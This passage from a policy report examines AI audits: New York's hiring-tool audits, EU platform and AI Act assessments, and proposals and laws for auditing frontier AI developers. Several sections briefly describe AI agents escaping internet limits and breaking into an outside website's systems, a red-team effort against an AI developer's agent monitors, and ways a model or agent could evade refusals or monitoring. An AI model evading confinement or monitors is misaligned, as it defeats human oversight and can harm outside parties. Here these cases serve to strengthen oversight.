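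Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and found that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition. Civil-society groups had warned the city that the definition would let employers exempt themselves.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex combined. Wright and colleagues found nine such ratios out of 386 in an earlier, smaller collection. The two results are closer than they look because a full audit includes about 20 ratios. If each ratio independently had a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, more than a third of such audits would contain at least one.

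Missing data make the published ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. In the example with 200 women and 200 men, another 40 people might have applied without stating their sex. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate would be 25% (60 of 240) if none of them cleared the cut-off and 42% (100 of 240) if all of them did. With the men's rate at 45%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.93.

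Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

An auditor may use invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used such data. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so that test would have made any model look fair.

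The calculations are simple. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes ITACA_144, a tool that the auditing firm Eticas built to automate them. Good data was harder to get. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing data and that non-disclosure agreements limited access to it. One auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records with "stellar results". One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

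### What followed a bad result in New York

Under Local Law 144, an employer with a bad ratio has to publish it but can keep using the tool. Other laws prohibit discrimination, so the published figure could help a rejected applicant who sues. An employer that doesn't publish the audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, which could theoretically reach $547,500 a year. Losing a discrimination case could cost much more, so some lawyers may advise against publishing. Several auditors said some clients paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

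The risk of a fine was also low. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same material. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office.

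DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decisions as one of his priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

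Employers therefore have more reason to expect an investigation than they did in 2023. But even under strict enforcement, Local Law 144 does not penalize an employer whose tool falls outside the law's definition of an automated employment decision tool, or one that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 and keeps using the tool unchanged.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, so it will need the audits too. Each company chooses its auditor, but it may not choose a firm that has sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. No firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

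The audits cover tasks ranging from removing illegal content to assessing the platform's wider risks. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round, which appeared in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. EY also audited Pinterest, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025).

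The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. Its methods include inspecting documents and code, watching staff carry out a procedure, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure independently. These methods suit a payroll system, which should work the same way next month, but are less suitable for a recommender system, which chooses what appears in a user's feed, because it keeps learning from new data.

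The Act requires platforms that offer several versions of a feed to let users switch between them. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected the recommendations, but did not report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG said it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year.

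The auditors also interpreted the same rule differently. Platforms may not show children advertising based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta's two platforms, EY took this to mean the age users state, which would miss a child who lies about it. EY said it had validated how YouTube separates children from adults, but published neither its method nor an error rate.

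Under Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), an auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Solarova and colleagues examined three subjects (recommender settings, protection of children and the use of sensitive data in advertising), and only TikTok received negative conclusions on any of them. KPMG also declined to give an opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect children, because the European Commission was already investigating it. Four reports are too few to show how often platforms fail.

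Solarova and colleagues object that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted to limited evidence, while the other platforms passed even though their evidence was not clearly better. This serious inconsistency may reflect a difference between two accounting firms, since KPMG audited only TikTok and EY audited the rest. A negative conclusion for lack of evidence also does not show that TikTok broke the rule.

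The auditors' methods may be better than they look, because the public versions of the reports leave out confidential annexes. Solarova and colleagues also accept that rigid methods might not suit very different platforms. They propose adding sock puppet tests, in which auditors would create accounts for invented children and record the advertisements shown to them. This would make auditors less reliant on what platforms say about themselves. In one study they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

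If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend remedies and a deadline. The platform has a month to adopt them or justify not doing so and taking other measures, and must publish its answer. The Commission can also investigate and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. So far the link between audits and penalties looks weak. The Commission's first fine under the Act, against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed.

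### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

New York and the Digital Services Act require audits of systems that people already use. The EU AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it or putting it into use.

The ranking model is a high-risk system, but its vendor may assess it without an outside assessor. The vendor first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the technical file against other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. If satisfied, it signs a declaration, adds a CE mark and registers the model in an EU database. The same procedure covers most of the Act's other listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and school admissions.

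AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, may need to be assessed by a notified body, which is an outside assessor approved by a national authority. So may biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Harmonised standards are technical standards written at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply.

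The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for these standards. They released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025 and then aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the main reasons legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the Act has therefore not required any conformity assessments, and it is too early to judge the results.

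On paper, a bad result has more serious consequences under the Act than in New York. A vendor may not sell a model until it meets the requirements. If the vendor later discovers that it does not, the vendor must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Regulators can order any of these steps and can fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no minimum selection ratio, so a vendor could pass its own model with a ratio of 0.67. A regulator might disagree, though usually only after the model was on sale.

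The table shows what the three laws require at each audit stage.

| Audit stage | Local Law 144 | Article 37 | AI Act self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | None; the law names the harm | Auditors check the platform's own risk assessment | The provider looks for risks |
| Standards identification and management | City rules define the ratio | Auditors interpret the Act's wording | The provider applies the Act and any standards |
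| Transparency infrastructure | None; auditors negotiate for data | Platforms must give auditors access to data and premises | Not needed; the provider has its own system |
| Data collection | Records from one or more employers, or test data | Documents, interviews and inspections | The provider's own files |
| Performance analysis | Ratios by sex and race | Tests that the auditor considers necessary | Tests against thresholds the provider sets |
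| Audit communication | Summary on the employer's website | Published report without confidential parts | Database entry; the technical file stays private |
| Advocacy | None | None | None |

### Audit washing, or a weak first attempt

There is good evidence of audit washing in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Such audits would leave a job applicant worse informed than no audit, because they offer reassurance without evidence.

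The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment can protect companies more than people. Publicity often doesn't lead to a remedy, even when the harm is obvious. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 reported AI incidents and found that the organisation responsible made a public statement in 51% of them. Only 25% of the incidents led to any remedy, such as compensation, and 20% led to a wider reform. These figures are rough because they come mainly from press reports and partly from a language model's labels, and they would not include private settlements.

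Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to breaches of Local Law 144. An employer that publishes a ratio based on the median, with a third of applicants missing, may be complying with the law. The problems are therefore a stronger argument for changing the law than for blaming individual employers. One auditor called Local Law 144 "the first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that helps improve later ones. Another said that the audits had led clients to document their systems and discuss responsible use. The published audits also gave researchers the figures they needed to show the law's flaws.

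Several changes to the law would be fairly simple. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register in which employers must file an audit before they use a tool. They also want audits to cover more groups, analyse applicants with missing data, and report results at the cut-offs employers actually use. A clearer definition of which tools the law covers is more important than any of these, because the other changes would affect only employers that admit the law applies to them. It would also be the hardest change to make, since vendors and employers have already lobbied successfully over the definition.

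The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to uses such as hiring without a completely new law. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Paying an outside assessor would not be enough if the vendor could still choose the data, as auditors in New York found.

With a legal minimum ratio, a bad result would have consequences, but employers and vendors would also have a stronger reason to manipulate the test. If New York set the minimum at 0.8 and kept its present rules, the ranking model could pass with its ratio of 0.90 at the median, even though the ratio for women at the employer's cut-off was 0.67. Before setting a minimum, the city would have to require results at the real cut-off and let the auditor, not the employer or vendor, select the records.

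## Third-party audits of frontier developers, since 2023

Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose models, on which an employer might build a hiring assistant. Outsiders have tested these models since at least GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluators still query a version of a model through an interface, usually before its release.

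Developers tend to treat this work as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can confirm companies' internal findings "where appropriate". OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), values them as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. An audit of the company itself would cover much more than these assessments do.

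### Why auditors need to examine the company

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The weakness was in how OpenAI confined and monitored its own agents, so testing a released model could not have revealed it.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is correct for the part of a company an auditor examined but wrong for the company as a whole. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot and also runs an internal coding agent with permission to change the developer's servers. An auditor could correctly find the chatbot safe and never learn that the agent exists.

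A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still carry it out when software splits the task into many steps. Good security in one place can also hide weaknesses elsewhere. If the developer protects the chatbot's interface well but stores the model's weights carelessly, a thief can copy the weights and run the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

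They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If a developer's records account for only 90% of the computing time it used, the rest might include an undisclosed training run, or the records might be sloppy, and either would matter to an auditor. An auditor also needs to find out who can delay a release and whether managers press safety staff to approve one early, since such pressure affects how far to trust the documents those staff write.

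The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with making weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence

For each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues checked the categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents that did not fit involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused little harm. This check is limited because the database misses harms that victims can't see.

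The proposal does not cover slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. It also mostly leaves out how one employer's hiring assistant treats women. Brundage and colleagues expect other assessments to cover particular uses, so an employer whose supplier had passed a frontier audit would still need to audit its own assistant.

### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Without such levels, two auditors can both report that they found no serious problems, even if one spent three weeks querying a model and the other spent two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

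| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks |
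| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal values, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, the training data, and any process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
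| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown way to break well-studied encryption | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

For example, a developer might claim that its internal agents cannot send data outside the company. At level 1, the auditor would read the policy and ask the staff responsible. At level 2, the auditor would also examine a sample of the agents' logs and try to get data out. A level 3 auditor would monitor the agents continuously and could investigate any system that seemed suspicious. At level 4, the auditor would rely on records that the developer could not secretly alter, and could visit a data centre with little warning.

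Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues designed level 4 for cases where nobody trusts the company, such as checking compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, they called level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They set level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies, governments and philanthropists invested heavily at once. The main difficulty is that an auditor has to be confident that nobody has left anything out, and an employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

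The levels are defined by what goes into an audit, such as time and access, on the assumption that more of these will produce fewer wrong conclusions. Nobody has tested this by measuring error rates at each level. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditor model white-box tools, they found that deeper access does not always help. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which would be a good start.

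Some of the paper's many contributors also have an interest in wider auditing, which would bring their employers more work. These employers include METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a developer's internal agents cannot reach the internet, given their current permissions and the current version of the monitoring software. If the developer gives the agents a web browser in April, the finding should lapse until somebody repeats the test.

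Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. An auditor might review the company's management once or twice a year, examine each major training run or serious incident as it happens, and use software to watch for changes in how the product behaves.

It is still unclear how much a product should have to change before an audit finding about it lapses. A strict rule might cancel findings every week over small updates, and customers would stop paying attention, while a loose rule would let the company keep advertising a result that no longer described its product.

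### Two assessments inside companies in 2026

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems by an "embedded" evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The assessment found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

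The second took place after the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August investigating what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far too much material for a few people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

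The OpenAI investigation is hard to place on the scale of assurance levels. The evaluators worked on site, which goes beyond level 1, but they had less time than level 1 auditors typically have and, unlike them, could not query the model. A list of what the evaluators could and could not examine would have been more useful to readers than a single number, which would have misled them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess developers continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request would have to give a specific reason. They want evaluators to begin with how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents, and whether the models pursue the intended goals. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

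Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Amodei promised to do so on a continuing basis. The heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. These promises do not guarantee that the next evaluators will be allowed to query the model they are investigating.

### What companies did about outside findings

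*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines whether companies act on the results of these evaluations. It covers 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as evidence that an identifiable model or developer might pose a credible safety hazard, as defined in the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

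For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and stated that the finding had prompted it. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

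The study defines a response strictly, so the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response may include faults that developers repaired quietly or without crediting the people who found them. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. Based on the published figures alone, companies could have acted on anywhere from 25 to all 179 findings.

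This uncertainty is a good argument for better rules, since neither the public nor the evaluator can tell whether a developer fixed a problem without announcing it or did not fix it at all. Researchers who studied hiring audits in New York had the same problem with employers that published nothing. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, as in the regulation of food, drugs and transport. Stephen Casper co-wrote the Belfer study and also contributed to the proposals by Brundage and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues, so the three sources are not fully independent.

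### State laws

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law requires leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone cause mass casualties or escapes its developer's control. Each year, they must also "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of compliance. NetChoice, a trade association that opposed the bill, said the audits would begin on 1 January 2028.

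California and New York had already passed laws on frontier models, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. The Illinois audit provides one. But because each company writes its own framework, an audit can confirm that a company followed it without establishing that the framework was adequate. The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of Brundage and colleagues' fourth proposed category, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots.

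Other states are regulating the auditors first. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a state commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators may consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape some of these measures.

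A register of AI auditors could cause trouble for journalists and academics if "audit" had the broad meaning that researchers give it. In an analysis written before the legislation passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined an AI auditor as someone who conducts certain audits on behalf of a third party. Under that definition, a newspaper that tested a hiring assistant for its own story would not have to register.

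### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. A bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026 would greatly expand the Illinois requirement, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Their auditors would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The federal attorney general, and in some cases state attorneys general, could seek civil penalties, but the main duties would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

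The White House has meanwhile obtained voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the signing). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

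| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

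The companies have set no date for finishing an audit. They also promised to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work with little to measure the company against. This could be useful if the auditor helps expose weak standards early, but an auditor who helps write the standards and then judges whether the company meets them has a conflict of interest.

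In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but her criticism is sound. One company could keep its promise with a three-week level 1 audit and another with years of level 3 monitoring, and both could advertise that they use an external auditor.

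### Who pays and who chooses

The practical case for letting developers pay their auditors is that developers have the money and benefit from customers' trust, while auditors need income to hire people who could earn more at the companies they audit. Governments struggle to recruit and keep such experts. Product testing firms such as Underwriters Laboratories show that the arrangement can work when customers avoid products without a trusted mark.

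The case against audited companies paying their auditors comes from financial auditing. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' reliance on a few large clients. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still soften a report to win next year's contract. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay, and they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

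In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Frontier auditors would find this hard to follow because there are few frontier developers. A firm whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying the same, would get 16.7% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher, although a firm could also take on other kinds of work.

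*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone at the campaign group ControlAI, argues more broadly that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. The second charge has some force at level 1. If three weeks of tests find nothing, the developer appears to have passed, although it has not shown that its system is safe. The objection is weaker at higher levels, where the company must open its records and an auditor can count an unjustified refusal against it.

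An auditor depends on the company for access as well as payment, so changing who pays would not be enough. A charity that takes no fee may still worry that the company will refuse it access after a harsh report. An outside body could collect fees from all developers, assign the auditors and enforce a fixed list of access rights. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, but the scheme would need a law to stop them from leaving whenever they disliked the auditor assigned to them.

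### Who accredits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It would write standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It would be a non-profit so that it could pay more than a government agency, but the government would approve its standards. The federal draft would instead give most of its licensing power to a Commerce Department centre, which would have clearer legal authority but could become a tool of whichever administration ran it.

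There is also a reasonable case for waiting to license auditors. The field has few experts, and a demanding licence could exclude academics and small non-profits while large accounting firms hired staff to complete the paperwork. Desai acknowledges that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each lack some of the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people do technical work under an accredited lead auditor, which seems a sensible compromise provided that the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole report.

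Accreditation matters more if companies gain something by passing. In 2025, the non-profit Fathom promoted a system that would give companies some legal immunity if they met certified standards (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). Immunity would give developers a strong reason to volunteer. But Brundage and colleagues, who include a Fathom employee, warn that granting broad immunity for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

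### How much to publish

Some secrecy protects the public. If an auditor discovers that a developer's monitor misses agents that spread a theft over many small steps, a detailed public report would help attackers until the developer fixed the monitor. Auditors with deep access could also leak a model's weights or a company's trade secrets. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers, about such risks and ways to reduce them.

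Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. Charnock and colleagues call for more disclosure, with detailed public reports at least every three months that include recommendations the company has not yet followed. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions.

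The record so far better supports the second approach. The Belfer Center's researchers could trace so few responses partly because companies were not required to publish them. Companies could withhold details that would help an attacker until after a repair, as is common with software vulnerabilities, but immediately tell the public that a serious fault existed and when they planned to fix it.

### Whether standards are ready

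NetChoice argued that the Illinois law is impossible to comply with. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and have demonstrated competence, but NetChoice says that neither the standards nor a profession able to apply them exists. NetChoice is an association of technology companies and has a commercial reason to oppose the audit requirement, but independent experts share part of its concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. Brundage and colleagues say that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI.

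Supporters of the law can answer that a deadline creates the demand that auditors need, since few firms will train staff to do audits that nobody has to buy. Other industries often introduced strict checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, began to require approval of new drugs after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Auditors also have some existing standards to build on, including a first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on evaluators' access and independence, and the ISO standards for auditing management systems.

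NetChoice's objection is much stronger against audits that would certify a model as safe than against the audit Illinois requires, because an auditor can use dated records and interviews to check whether a company followed its own framework. For example, if the company promised a security test before every release, the auditor can ask for the test reports and compare their dates with the release dates. However, a developer can make this audit easier to pass by promising less. Illinois could discourage that by setting minimum contents for the frameworks, but legislators would then have to decide which tests are reliable enough to require.
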